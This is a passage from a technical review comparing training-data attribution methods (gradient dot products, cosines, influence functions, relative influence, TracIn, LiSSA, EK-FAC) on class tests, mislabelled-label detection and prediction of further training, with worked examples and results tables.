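Hanawa and colleagues attribute this to the length of the gradients. Suppose the query is a cat image whose gradient has length 1. One training image is another cat, with a gradient of length 1 and a cosine of 0.9 with the query. Another is a truck mislabelled as a frog, with a gradient of length 50 and a cosine of 0.05. The dot products are 0.9 for the cat and 2.5 for the truck, so the dot product ranks the truck higher, while the cosine ranks the cat higher.

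The truck also ranks first for other queries. If the best proper match always scores 0.9, the truck's gradient is long enough to outscore it with a cosine of just over 0.018, and many unrelated queries will reach that cosine by chance.

The same argument applies to the influence function and the Fisher kernel, because each is a dot product of gradients after multiplication by the square root of the inverse matrix. In the CIFAR-10 network, the unnormalised scores picked only the very few training images whose gradients were extremely long after this multiplication. For the news headlines, the influence function returned the same story, about the death of a Greek judoka, for a query about a California election poll and for one about hiring at IBM. The gradient cosine returned a story about another election poll for the first query and one about IBM's third quarter for the second.

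### Relative influence

Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) noticed in *RelatIF* that influence functions kept returning the same mislabelled or odd examples, and proposed relative influence as a remedy. Relative influence finds the training example that could change the query's loss the most if each example could change the model's overall predictions by only a fixed amount.

If $z$ gets extra weight $\varepsilon$, the query's loss changes by $\varepsilon\,\text{IF}(q,z)$ in size. The average squared change in loss over the outcomes the model itself predicts is $\varepsilon^2\,\text{IF}(z,z)$, where $\text{IF}(z,z)$ is the self-influence of $z$. Capping that average at $\delta^2$ limits $\varepsilon$ to $\delta/\sqrt{\text{IF}(z,z)}$, so the largest possible effect on the query is proportional to the size of

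$$\text{RelatIF}(q,z) = \frac{\text{IF}(q,z)}{\sqrt{\text{IF}(z,z)}}$$

Dividing by the square root of the query's self-influence as well would give the preconditioned cosine, but this would not change the ranking because the query's self-influence is the same for every training example. In a second version, Barshan and colleagues instead cap the distance the parameters move, so the denominator becomes the length of $H^{-1}g_z$.

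On a CIFAR-10 network with 24,234 parameters, the influence function's top choices for 10,000 test images included only 2,279 different training images, compared with 8,336 for relative influence. The model gave the labels of the chosen images an average probability of 0.43 for the influence function and 0.93 for relative influence, so the influence function mostly chose images that were hard for the model to classify.

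Normalisation and curvature are therefore separate choices, and the last three rows of the table of success rates vary them independently. Switching from the dot product to the cosine raises every average. Adding the inverse Hessian lowers every average, with or without normalisation. In some individual results, however, relative influence beat the gradient cosine on the subclass test, by 80% to 72% for the logistic regression on news headlines, and for both models on one of the numerical tabular datasets, where the differences were at most about one standard deviation between runs.

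Normalisation did not fix every case. Relative influence still returned the same story for both the California poll headline and the IBM headline, this time one about a dispute in Yasser Arafat's family over his medical records. Long gradients cannot explain this, because relative influence divides out their length.

On CIFAR-10 with logistic regression, the normalised Fisher kernel passed the class test for 99% of queries and relative influence for 13%. The two methods should have produced the same ranking, because the Fisher matrix and the Hessian are identical in logistic regression, where the curvature of the loss depends on the predicted probabilities and not on the labels. Either Hanawa and colleagues estimated the Fisher matrix from the actual labels instead of the model's predictions, which gives a different matrix, or at least one of the inverses was inaccurate. Barshan and colleagues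 found that the two matrices returned similar examples. Influence functions may therefore have done poorly partly because of the approximation, rather than because of curvature itself.

### Same class and actual effect

The gradient cosine's near-perfect score on the class test owes a lot to the label, which is part of the gradient. For logistic regression, Hanawa and colleagues show that the gradient cosine splits into two factors:

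$$\cos(g_q, g_z) = \cos(r_q, r_z)\,\cos(x_q, x_z)$$

Here $x$ is the input and $r$ is the residual, the predicted probabilities minus a list with 1 at the label and 0 elsewhere. Suppose there are three classes, cat, dog and frog, and the model gives a query cat the probabilities (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), so its residual is (−0.2, 0.1, 0.1). A training cat with probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) has the residual (−0.3, 0.2, 0.1), whose cosine with the query's residual is 0.98. A training dog with probabilities (0.2, 0.7, 0.1) has the residual (0.2, −0.3, 0.1), whose cosine with the query's residual is −0.65. Two examples with the same label can never have a negative residual cosine, since each entry has the same sign in both residuals.

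This helps explain how the gradient cosine passed the class test for every CIFAR-10 query even though the logistic regression classified only 35% of test images correctly. The residuals alone did no better than chance on the subclass test, where the cosine scored 75%, so the cosine must also depend on the rest of the gradient.

Requiring an explanation to return an example of the right class is reasonable, but a matching class does not show that the example affected the prediction. On Koh and Liang's 1s and 7s, the dot product would pass the identical class test for any image the model classifies as a 7, and identifying the harmful 7s would not improve the influence function's score.

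Barshan and colleagues tested the effect of removal with a logistic regression on MNIST. For each of 100 test images, they deleted the top training example chosen by each method, one at a time, and retrained from the same random seed. The test image's loss changed by an average of 0.0106 for the influence function's choice, 0.0086 for relative influence and 0.0048 for the nearest neighbour in pixel space. The standard errors are between 0.002 and 0.003, so the first two are not clearly different. Removing the influence function's choices changed the training-set losses more than ten times as much as removing those of relative influence. The outliers that users would reject as explanations did affect the test image's loss, but they also affected many other predictions. The experiment did not include the plain gradient cosine.

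The CIFAR-10 models of Hanawa and colleagues could not easily settle the matter either. They first trained these models on all 50,000 training images, then trained them again on a random 5,000 of those images, which they scored. Removing one of the 5,000 and repeating only the second stage would not erase what the model had learned from that image in the first stage.

Bae and colleagues use a removal test to check whether the top-scoring training examples affect a prediction or merely share the query's class. For each of 100 correctly classified queries, they delete those examples, retrain, and see whether the model now gets the query wrong. Their baseline deletes random examples from the query's own class, because thinning out a class can cause errors on its own. A method that only returned same-class examples would do no better than this baseline. Testing one method takes 1,800 training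 runs, because each query needs three runs at each of six deletion sizes. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, a 2025 paper, applies the removal test to a three-layer network with only 500 training examples, which is quick to retrain.

### Later evidence

Software documentation reflects this recommendation. The documentation of Alibi, a library for explaining model predictions, cites Hanawa and colleagues for the warning that the gradient dot product can return examples of the wrong class. *Quanda* (Bareeva, Yolcu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a toolkit for evaluating attribution methods. Its documentation lists class and subclass detection under downstream evaluation and puts the LDS in a separate group called ground truth.

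Nobody seems to have repeated the full comparison in 2025 or 2026, and the partial evidence from 2025 is mixed. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) reports disappointing results from influence functions, consistent with the earlier finding that they favour high-loss and atypical images. It also shows that relative influence with very large damping ranks examples much as gradient cosine does, which is expected because such damping makes the inverse Hessian close to a multiple of the identity. But *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) reports that on MNIST the influence function returned well-formed 0s for a query 0, and occasionally a 6 that resembled it. Both observations come from looking at example images.

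The closest numerical counterpart is in a slightly older paper, *DualView* (Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues, 2024), which ran the class and subclass tests with an influence function restricted to the network's last layer. Its gradient similarity score uses gradients of the output instead of the loss and divides by the length of the training gradient. On MNIST, the influence function passed the class test for 11% of queries and gradient similarity for 98%. On CIFAR-10, the influence function passed the class test for 84% of queries and gradient similarity for 87%, but on the subclass test the rates were 48% and 84%. Yolcu and colleagues suspect that the influence function failed on MNIST because that network's last layer has far fewer parameters.

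The researchers also added a fixed pattern to some training images of one class. They then added it to test images of other classes and kept those that the network now assigned to the altered class. The top training example for each of these should have the pattern. Gradient similarity found one that did for 98% of queries on MNIST and 50% on CIFAR-10, where only 72 test images were misclassified this way. The influence function never did. This is better evidence than a matching label, since the researchers knew why the network had made the mistake, but it covers only the last-layer version of the influence function.

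When Yolcu and colleagues used the same scores to look for mislabelled training images, the ranking of the two methods reversed. On MNIST, the influence function scored 0.99 out of 1 and gradient similarity scored 0.03, where random guessing would score 0.5.

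## Finding mislabelled training examples

When Pruthi and colleagues gave 10% of the training images in CIFAR-10 a wrong label, a network's test accuracy fell from 93.4% to 87.0%. Someone who knows which labels are suspect can check them or delete the examples. In Yolcu and colleagues' experiment, the influence function found mislabelled examples much better than a gradient score did. Curvature probably doesn't explain the difference, because their gradient score ignored the loss, which can reveal a wrong label.

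### Self-influence and harm to a clean set

There are two common ways to rank the suspects. Self-influence needs no outside reference. With the dot product, it is the squared length of an example's own gradient, and the influence function puts the inverse Hessian in between:

$$g_z\cdot g_z = \lVert g_z\rVert^2 \qquad\text{or}\qquad g_z^{\top}H^{-1}g_z$$

A person then inspects the list from the top. The gradient cosine can't produce such a list, because the cosine of any gradient with itself is 1.

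The other ranking needs a small set $V$ of examples with verified labels. It scores each training example by its total effect on them:

$$\sum_{q\in V} g_q\cdot g_z \qquad\text{or}\qquad \sum_{q\in V} g_q^{\top}H^{-1}g_z$$

The examples with the most negative scores do the most harm. *Detecting and Rectifying Noisy Labels* (2025) explains that mislabelled examples are likely to be among them because their gradients tend to be very long and to point against those of normal examples.

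Both properties come from the residual, the predicted probabilities minus the label. As with the cosine in logistic regression, the dot product of two last-layer gradients factors into the dot product of the residuals times the dot product of the inputs. Suppose the classes are cat, dog and frog, all the images below show cats, and the dot product of any two of their last-layer inputs is 1. The verified cat has the residual (−0.2, 0.1, 0.1).

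| Training image of a cat | Predicted probabilities | Residual | Self-influence | Dot product with the verified cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled cat | (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | (−0.2, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Labelled dog, early in training | (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.8, −0.9, 0.1) | 1.46 | −0.24 |
| Labelled dog, after the model has memorised it | (0.05, 0.9, 0.05) | (0.05, −0.1, 0.05) | 0.015 | −0.015 |

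Early in training, the wrong label makes self-influence 24 times as large and turns the dot product with the verified cat negative. Once the model has memorised the label, the gradient is small, so the mislabelled cat has lower self-influence than the correctly labelled one, and the dot product is only slightly negative. The stage of training at which a researcher computes the scores can therefore matter as much as the method.

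The inverse Hessian could help when the model has memorised a mislabelled example. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, explains that an example which resembles many others has low self-influence, because the others would keep its loss low without it, while a mislabelled example typically has no others like it. Curvature measures this support from the other examples. If the curvature is 4 along one direction and 0.25 along another, an example with gradient (2, 0) has a squared gradient length of 4 and a self-influence of 1 under the influence function. An example with gradient (0, 1) has a squared length of 1 and a self-influence of 4. So the influence function can rank an example with a short gradient high if the gradient lies in a direction that few other examples use. It would do the same for a correctly labelled photo of a cat taken from a strange angle.

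### TracIn against influence functions in 2020

To create label errors, Pruthi and colleagues trained a model on correct labels, then gave 10% of the training images the wrong label to which this model assigned the highest probability. They trained a new network, a ResNet-56, which fitted 99.6% of the altered training labels, so it had memorised nearly all of the errors.

They ranked the images by self-influence using only the last layer's parameters. For TracIn, they summed over checkpoints taken every 30 epochs, where an epoch is one pass through the training data. For the influence function, they inverted the last layer's Hessian directly. TracIn found more than 80% of the mislabelled images in the first 20% of its ranking. The influence function found less than 50%, as did representer points, which explain a prediction as a weighted sum over training examples.

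On MNIST, "Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent" computed influence functions over all 240,000 parameters of a smaller network, which required estimating the inverse Hessian. The estimates sometimes failed to converge and the scores were noisy, so the paper used a lower learning rate and larger batches to address these problems. TracIn again did better than influence functions at finding mislabelled examples.

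TracIn differed from the influence function in two ways in this comparison. It used no Hessian, and it had checkpoints from early in training, when a mislabelled image still had a large gradient, while the influence function had only the final model. Different checkpoints also found different errors, with more mislabelled deer and frogs at epoch 30 and more trucks at epoch 150. A gradient dot product at the final checkpoint alone would have isolated the effect of the Hessian, but Pruthi and colleagues did not include one in the comparison. They warn that a single final model could give noisy scores.

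### The dot product on two toy datasets

Yang and colleagues compared the gradient dot product and the influence function on the same fully trained model. In their linear example, the two scores agreed almost perfectly, and both were negative for the mislabelled points. They then trained a small network on 200 points in two interleaved half-moons, 20 of them with flipped labels. There, the dot product still separated the flipped points from the normal ones, but the influence function mixed them together.

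Yang and colleagues think inaccuracies in the inverse Hessian are the likely cause, but the network has only about 1,200 parameters, few enough to compute the inverse exactly. Another possible cause is the Hessian itself, because negative or near-zero eigenvalues would distort the score even if the inverse were exact. The experiment is one picture of one trained network, which isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

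### Removing the worst 5% of real labels

In their main experiment, Yang and colleagues used datasets with human labelling errors. CIFAR-10N contains the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, each labelled by three annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk. It comes in three versions. The "aggregate" version uses the majority vote and has 9.03% wrong labels, the "random" version uses the first annotator's label and has 17.23%, and the "worst" version uses the worst of the three labels and has 40.21%. CIFAR-100N is a similar dataset with 100 classes, and Animal-10N contains photographs of ten kinds of animal.

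They fine-tuned a ResNet-34, scored the training images by their effect on a validation set, deleted the 5% with the worst scores and retrained on the rest. The table gives test accuracy in percent, with the standard deviation over five runs.

| Method | CIFAR-10N aggregate | CIFAR-10N random | CIFAR-10N worst | CIFAR-100N | Animal-10N | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No removal | 91.62 | 90.25 | 85.66 | 56.41 | 80.54 | 80.90 |
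| TracIn | 90.48 ± 0.12 | 88.09 ± 0.24 | 85.18 ± 1.05 | 56.47 ± 1.87 | 80.12 ± 0.57 | 80.07 |
| EK-FAC | 91.76 ± 0.23 | 90.47 ± 0.10 | 83.25 ± 0.38 | 59.91 ± 0.90 | 80.89 ± 0.54 | 81.26 |
| DataInf | 91.88 ± 0.39 | 90.79 ± 0.21 | 86.22 ± 0.13 | 58.40 ± 0.22 | 81.60 ± 0.23 | 81.78 |
| LiSSA | 92.13 ± 0.29 | 90.98 ± 0.16 | 85.97 ± 0.47 | 59.24 ± 0.39 | 81.93 ± 0.14 | 82.05 |
| Self-influence, LiSSA | 91.91 ± 0.17 | 90.66 ± 0.35 | 85.73 ± 0.41 | 61.56 ± 0.56 | 81.23 ± 0.24 | 82.22 |
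| Gradient dot product | 92.42 ± 0.17 | 90.82 ± 0.08 | 86.31 ± 0.35 | 60.59 ± 0.20 | 81.19 ± 0.22 | 82.27 |
| Self-influence, gradient norm | 92.03 ± 0.09 | 90.43 ± 0.24 | 86.00 ± 0.18 | 61.99 ± 0.29 | 81.82 ± 0.34 | 82.45 |
| Dot product, five-model ensemble | 92.26 ± 0.19 | 91.28 ± 0.29 | 86.50 ± 0.35 | 62.25 ± 0.54 | 82.35 ± 0.55 | 82.93 |

DataInf, in the fourth row, replaces the inverse Hessian with a closed-form approximation.

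The dot product's average is 0.22 points above LiSSA's, but only because of CIFAR-100N, where it was 1.35 points ahead. Without that dataset, LiSSA would lead by 0.07 on average. LiSSA was better by 0.16 on the random version of CIFAR-10N and by 0.74 on Animal-10N. The gaps on the three versions of CIFAR-10N are about the size of the spread between runs and, with five runs each, are no more than two standard errors. The gaps on CIFAR-100N and Animal-10N are too large to be explained by variation between runs, but they favour different methods.

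Among the self-influence scores, the gradient norm beat LiSSA's version by 0.23 points on average and did better in four of the five columns. On CIFAR-100N, both self-influence scores beat both scores based on the validation set, so the choice of ranking mattered more there than the choice of matrix.

Yang and colleagues write that nearly every method did better than removing no examples, the exception being EK-FAC on the worst version of CIFAR-10N. Their figures contain other exceptions, such as TracIn, which fell below the no-removal baseline in four of the five columns. They attribute TracIn's poor results to summing scores from many checkpoints, which may cancel each other out. Summing over checkpoints had seemed to help in 2020, but Pruthi and colleagues were summing squared gradient lengths, which are never negative and so can't cancel.

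The pattern also depends on the network. A vision transformer (ViT) averaged 69.07% across three datasets with LiSSA and 69.28% with the dot product. For MLP-Mixer, an image classifier built without convolutions or attention, LiSSA reached 61.58%, EK-FAC 61.65% and the dot product 61.55%. These differences are too small to favour any of the three methods.

### The gain from the ensemble

The ensemble had the highest average. Yang and colleagues made five copies of the finished model, randomly disabled a few parameters in each (a technique called dropout) and averaged the dot products over the copies. This ensemble beat LiSSA by 0.88 points and the single dot product by 0.66, so three quarters of its lead over LiSSA comes from averaging over copies rather than from dropping the Hessian. A fair test of the Hessian would average LiSSA's scores over the same five copies.

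An ensemble is more practical when each score is quick to compute. This is a reason to use the dot product, separate from the claim that its scores are more accurate.

It is hard to say why the ensemble helped, because the reported results don't change with the dropout rate. Yang and colleagues tried rates of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.5 on four datasets, and within each dataset the mean and standard deviation are identical to the second decimal for all three rates. They conclude that the method is not sensitive to the dropout rate. But disabling half the parameters should change at least a few of the deleted images, and retraining alone would normally change the last digit, so the dropout rate may have had no effect in the code. Larger ensembles didn't clearly help either. On CIFAR-100N, accuracy was 62.25% with five copies, 61.59% with fifteen and 62.25% with twenty.

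### The speed difference

On CIFAR-10N, the dot products took 0.03 seconds, LiSSA 7.67 seconds and EK-FAC 22.54 seconds, so the dot product was about 250 times as fast as LiSSA and 750 times as fast as EK-FAC. On Animal-10N, Yang and colleagues report that it was more than 800 times as fast as EK-FAC. These times exclude computing the gradients, which every method needs and which took another 65 seconds on CIFAR-10N. With the gradients included, the totals are about 65, 73 and 88 seconds respectively, and EK-FAC takes 1.35 times as long as the dot product.

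The running times also suggest that the scores used only the network's last layer. CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N have the same number of images, and their ResNet-34s differ only in the size of the last layer, which has ten times as many outputs for CIFAR-100N. Yet the dot products and EK-FAC both took eight to nine times as long on CIFAR-100N. If the scores did come from the last layer, the experiment provides little evidence about curvature in the rest of the network, where the inverse Hessian is much harder to estimate.

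### LiSSA or EK-FAC

The two main approximations of the inverse Hessian also performed differently, with LiSSA beating EK-FAC in four of the five columns, and by 2.72 points on the worst version of CIFAR-10N. Zhu and Cangelosi's error analysis in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* would predict the opposite.

LiSSA's error comes from the terms left out when the series stops and from the noise of random batches. Even after 2,000 rounds, the minimum Klochkov and Liu recommend for Mistral, 13.5% of the answer is still missing along a flat direction. EK-FAC's error comes from wrong eigenvalues.

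Zhu and Cangelosi conclude that EK-FAC's error is significantly smaller than LiSSA's for large models, since EK-FAC needs no repeated rounds. This doesn't follow from their derivation, which assumes that EK-FAC has the exact eigenvectors and is wrong only about the eigenvalues. That assumption leaves out the errors from treating inputs and gradients as independent and each layer as separate. More rounds and larger batches also reduce LiSSA's error, while EK-FAC's stays the same however long the computation runs. Neither point is enough to determine which method has the larger error in a particular network.

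LiSSA can perform poorly even on models that fit its theory. Yang and colleagues also trained logistic regressions, for which they call LiSSA the most suitable method. To defend these models against inputs altered to cause mistakes, they flipped the labels of the training examples that each method identified as most harmful. On CelebA, a dataset of face attributes, accuracy was 75.33% without the defence, 68.68% with LiSSA, 77.36% with EK-FAC and 77.28% with the dot product.

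Zhu and Cangelosi also tested self-influence by replacing 10% of the labels at random, retraining and ranking the examples. They report that it was effective at finding the errors. They then ranked the original MNIST training set and judged 16 of the top 20 digits to be mislabelled or ambiguous, such as 3s that look more like 8s. They describe self-influence as better grounded than simpler rules such as ranking by loss, but did not compare it with the loss or the gradient norm.

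*Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) reports that influence functions found over 90% of the flipped labels in MNIST, with less than 1% false positives. On CheXpert, a chest X-ray dataset, mislabelled images also scored higher on average, but the separation was less distinct, which the paper attributes partly to using a Hessian for the last layer only. Without a gradient score for comparison, these results don't show how much the Hessian helped.

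### Accuracy after removal as a test of curvature

Removing the worst-scoring 5% and retraining tests only the choice of which 2,500 or so images to delete. The order within that group and the size of the scores don't matter. Wrong labels already stand out in the gradients, so a crude score can find many of the same images as a precise one.

Deleting 2,500 images does little to reduce the noise in the worst version of CIFAR-10N, which has about 20,100 wrong labels. A method that deleted only wrong labels would leave 37.1% of the remaining labels wrong, compared with 40.2% after random deletion. Every real method falls near that narrow range, and retraining adds its own variation. In the aggregate version, perfect deletion would cut the share of wrong labels from 9.0% to 4.2%, which leaves more room for differences, but baseline accuracy is already 91.62% and the best method gained 0.8 points.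 When Yang and colleagues had the ensemble remove between 2.5% and 10% of the images, accuracy stayed between 92.26% and 92.50%.

Summing over a validation set also hides errors, because a score can be wrong about most individual queries and still have the right sign on average. Yang and colleagues claim only that the dot product gets this sign right, assuming that adding examples similar to the validation set reduces the validation loss.

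### Counting the errors found

Researchers can count how many wrong labels a method finds if they planted the errors or have a corrected set of labels. *Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima* (Ye, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured ROC AUC on the same CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N labels. ROC AUC is the probability that a method ranks a random mislabelled image as more suspect than a random correctly labelled one, so guessing gives 50%.

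| Method | CIFAR-10N aggregate | CIFAR-10N random | CIFAR-10N worst | CIFAR-100N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 53.9 | 61.6 | 65.7 | 56.1 |
| LiSSA, final model | 59.7 | 59.8 | 65.8 | 57.5 |
| LiSSA, best checkpoint | 63.7 | 73.5 | 79.0 | 54.0 |
| GEX | 87.4 | 91.1 | 93.3 | 90.2 |
| Ye and colleagues' method | 96.1 | 96.6 | 96.5 | 90.8 |

TracIn and LiSSA were both weak, and neither was consistently better. Ye and colleagues found that, for both methods, detection rose and fell with validation accuracy during training. Both became ineffective once the model had converged on the noisy labels, as the memorised cat example would suggest. Yang and colleagues worry about training too little, but with noisy labels, training too long is also a problem.

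GEX, which averages over several copies of the finished model, each trained further, did far better at detection here. But in Yang and colleagues' removal test, its accuracy of 81.49% was below that of both LiSSA and the single dot product. They define GEX as an average of dot products, which may not be the version that Ye and colleagues ran. If the two versions are similar, a very large difference in detection made little difference to accuracy after removal.

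Ye and colleagues' method first tunes the model on the clean validation set, so that it no longer fits the wrong labels. It then computes a form of self-influence, $g_z^{\top}H_V^{-1}g_z$, where $H_V$ is the Hessian of the validation loss. When they kept the tuned model but used the standard influence function, the ROC AUC on the worst version of CIFAR-10N dropped from 96.5% to 41.5%. The improvement might come mainly from measuring the size of each training gradient at a model that hasn't memorised the errors. Their main comparison doesn't include the plain squared gradient length at the same tuned model, which would test this.

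The clearest win for the inverse Hessian comes from Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*. They trained a ResNet-18 on 45,000 CIFAR-10 images with 20% random label errors, then ranked the images by estimated harm to the model's performance on 5,000 images with verified labels. Their main measure is the area under the precision-recall curve, which is higher when more of the errors are near the top of the list. A random list scores about 0.2 and a perfect one scores 1. They represented the verified images by the gradient of the loss, and also tried the gradients of the logit (the network's raw score for the correct class) and the margin by which that score exceeds the highest score for any other class.

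| Method | Loss | Logit | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient dot product | 0.401 | 0.345 | 0.402 |
| TracIn | 0.349 | 0.602 | 0.468 |
| LiSSA | 0.535 | 0.421 | 0.587 |

LiSSA beat the single-model dot product in every column, and with the loss, the gap of 0.134 is several times the spread between runs. TracIn, which also has no Hessian, matched LiSSA's best result when it used the logit instead. One likely reason is that when the model already classifies a verified image confidently, the gradient of the loss is almost zero but the gradient of the logit is not. Here, using checkpoints and a better-chosen query gradient helped about as much as using curvature.

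Li and colleagues attribute the disagreement between the methods only partly to inaccuracy. In a logistic regression on images of clothing, where they could compute the Hessian accurately, ranking examples by the effect of one gradient step was nearly uncorrelated with ranking them using the inverse Hessian. The two scores measure different things, so they would disagree even with a perfect inverse Hessian.

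They also deleted the top 10% of each list and retrained. Test accuracy rose by 3.20 points for TracIn with the logit, 2.21 for LiSSA with the margin and 1.06 for TracIn with the loss, and fell after random deletion. The gains were larger when more of the deleted images were mislabelled (83%, 78% and 54%, respectively). So accuracy after removal can distinguish methods whose deletions differ this much.

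## Predicting what further training does to a finished model

A method that finds wrong labels may not predict how further training will change a model. Wei and colleagues tested this by training finished models a little more, with and without a particular example, and comparing the change in a query's loss with the score each method gave that example. The gradient dot product was among the most accurate methods at first but became less accurate as the extra training went on. The accuracy of most of the influence functions stayed steady but lower.

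### Contribution and sensitivity

Leave-one-out retraining measures how much an example contributed to the model, and TracIn follows the example's effect through saved checkpoints. Someone who downloads a finished model from Hugging Face often can't use either method, and neither can a developer who kept no checkpoints and can't afford to rerun the training.

With only the final model, we cannot find out what an example contributed to training. Wei and colleagues therefore ask how sensitive the finished model is to the example if training continues. This sensitivity can differ a lot from the example's past contribution. A model might have learned the boiling point of ethanol from a textbook page early in training, then seen the figure so often that the page's gradient is now nearly zero. Leaving the page out of further training would change almost nothing, even though it contributed a great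 deal earlier.

For a logistic regression with a single minimum, training to the minimum without the example gives the same parameters whether it starts from scratch or from the finished model, but a neural network can reach different parameters depending on where training starts.

### Training on with and without one example

Let $\theta^f$ be the final parameters, and let $\Delta$ and $\Delta_{-z}$ be the changes that further training makes with all the data and with example $z$ left out. The reference score of $z$ for a query with loss $L_q$ is

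$$a_z = \mathbb{E}\left[L_q(\theta^f+\Delta_{-z}) - L_q(\theta^f+\Delta)\right]$$

where the average is over the random order in which training goes through the examples.

Suppose the ethanol model has a loss of 0.50 on the query. Another pass through all the documents lowers the loss to 0.46, and a pass without the textbook page lowers it to 0.48. The page's score is the difference, 0.02, so the page helps. Comparing 0.48 with the original 0.50 would wrongly suggest that leaving out the page helps, because further training lowers the loss anyway.

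Wei and colleagues make the measure less noisy by subtracting a small multiple of the example's loss from every batch, rather than deleting the example from the batch it appears in. The multiple is one divided by the number of training examples. With 1,000 examples in batches of 100, an example normally appears once per epoch with a weight of 1/100, and ten subtractions of 1/1,000 cancel it. The result then depends less on which batch the example falls in.

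They also changed what they subtract to remove the effect of further training. On two datasets, subtracting the loss after training on all the data left every score shifted by an amount that varied from epoch to epoch, so in their main results they subtract the average over all the runs that leave out one example.

For each query, this gives one list of reference scores and one list of scores from each method. Wei and colleagues measure how well a method's list agrees with the reference list by taking the cosine similarity between them. This is separate from the gradient cosine, which is one of the methods being tested. Multiplying all of a method's scores by a positive constant doesn't change the agreement, but adding a constant to them does.

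### Six datasets and eight methods

The small networks have two hidden layers of 128 units each.

| Dataset | Task | Model | Examples left out in turn | Longest further training | Step size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | Predict the strength of concrete | Small network | 100 | 500 epochs | 0.03 |
| Energy | Predict energy efficiency | Small network | 100 | 500 epochs | 0.03 |
| FICO | Classify credit records | Small network | 100 | 200 epochs | 0.0001 |
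| Folktables | Predict whether a person earns over $50,000 | Small network | 100 | 25 epochs | 0.0001 |
| CIFAR-10 | Classify photographs | ResNet-9 | 50 | 10 epochs | 0.04 |
| SST-2 | Classify the sentiment of a text | BERT | 50 | 1 epoch | 0.000001 |

The step sizes are a tenth of those in the original training, except on Folktables, where they are a hundredth. Wei and colleagues repeated every run with 100 random orders. As queries, they used all the test examples from the two regression datasets and 100 random ones from each of the other datasets.

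The two first-order methods are the gradient dot product and the gradient cosine. The other six use curvature. Conjugate gradient and one version of LiSSA use the Gauss-Newton matrix, and a second version of LiSSA uses the true Hessian. EK-FAC and DataInf use approximations that take less computation. The last is a simplified form of TRAK, which randomly projects the gradients to a lower dimension and builds a Gauss-Newton matrix from the projected gradients. TRAK normally averages over many separately trained models, but here there was only one.

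Conjugate gradient took too long to run on CIFAR-10 and SST-2, and the true-Hessian version of LiSSA ran out of memory on SST-2.

### Agreement with further training

The dot product's agreement with the reference was highest at or near the start of further training, then declined at a rate that varied by dataset. The gradient cosine's agreement followed a similar curve but was usually a little lower. DataInf generally agreed with the reference slightly more than the dot product did.

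Conjugate gradient and LiSSA stayed level or improved as training went on, but they never reached the first-order methods' peak within the training that Wei and colleagues ran. On Folktables, conjugate gradient overtook the first-order methods after they had decayed. Conjugate gradient and LiSSA gave similar results on the first three datasets, and LiSSA seemed to get worse as the models grew. EK-FAC did worse than LiSSA on Concrete, Energy and FICO, and as well or better on the other three.

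Two curvature methods, single-model TRAK and the true-Hessian version of LiSSA, predicted the effects of further training poorly. The true-Hessian version of LiSSA was consistently worse than the Gauss-Newton version.

The methods ranked in a similar order when Wei and colleagues measured agreement with a rank correlation instead of cosine similarity, and when they used Adam instead of plain gradient steps for the further training on the four tabular datasets. With Adam, though, the agreement of the first-order methods peaked after a few epochs on Folktables, and that of conjugate gradient and LiSSA also rose and then fell on Concrete and Energy.

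### Why the dot product fades

The formula for a limited number of training steps predicts the decay. At first the curvature has had no time to act, so every direction gets the same weight, as in the dot product. Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, derive a version that doesn't need a quadratic loss or a model at its minimum. If $D_t$ is the rate at which the parameters after $t$ steps change with the weight of $z$, then

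$$D_T = -\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\eta_t\, g_z(\theta_t) \;-\; \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\eta_t H_t D_t$$

Here $\eta_t$ is the step size and $H_t$ is the Hessian of the loss at step $t$. TracIn includes only the first sum. The second sum is the effect of earlier changes on later steps, and it is zero for a single step because $D_0 = 0$.

The second sum can do more than weaken the pull of an example. Schioppa and colleagues report that the most negative eigenvalue in their ResNet experiments was about −5. Along such a direction, the slope pushes the parameters further from where they would have been, and the gap widens with every step. For a quadratic loss and a step size of 0.01, the weights of a direction with curvature 5 and one with curvature −5 are:

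| | 1 step | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further training, curvature 5 | 0.010 | 0.080 | 0.199 |
| Further training, curvature −5 | 0.010 | 0.126 | 26.1 |
| Dot product, either direction | 0.010 | 0.100 | 1.000 |

After ten steps, the dot product is a fair approximation. After a hundred, it gives equal weight to two directions whose true weights differ by a factor of more than 100. The undamped influence function gives them weights of 0.2 and −0.2, which is almost exactly right for the first direction but has the wrong sign for the second. A real loss is not quadratic, so the second weight would not keep growing like this for long, but even brief growth can spoil the prediction.

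Negative curvature is also a plausible reason why the true Hessian did worse than the Gauss-Newton matrix, which has no negative eigenvalues. Damping has to be larger than the magnitude of the most negative eigenvalue, and Wei and colleagues used 0.01. If any of their models had an eigenvalue like the one in Schioppa and colleagues' ResNet, this damping was 500 times too small.

Schioppa and colleagues conclude that even a method that accounts for all of these terms must eventually fail. Every influence estimate assumes that a small change in the weight of one example causes a proportionally small change in the parameters. Two training runs that differ only in that weight can drift so far apart that the assumption no longer holds, even when both see the same batches in the same order. In their experiments with BERT and a ResNet, predictions became less accurate as training went on. Wei and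 colleagues find this decline mainly in the first-order methods.

### The damping favoured long training

The influence functions might have done better at the start with more damping. Under Bae and colleagues' rule, damping should equal one divided by the product of the step size and the number of steps. On CIFAR-10, with a step size of 0.04, a damping of 0.01 corresponds to 2,500 steps of plain gradient descent. For 11 steps, the rule gives a damping of about 2.3, more than 200 times as large. On FICO, where the step size is much smaller, 0.01 corresponds to a million steps.

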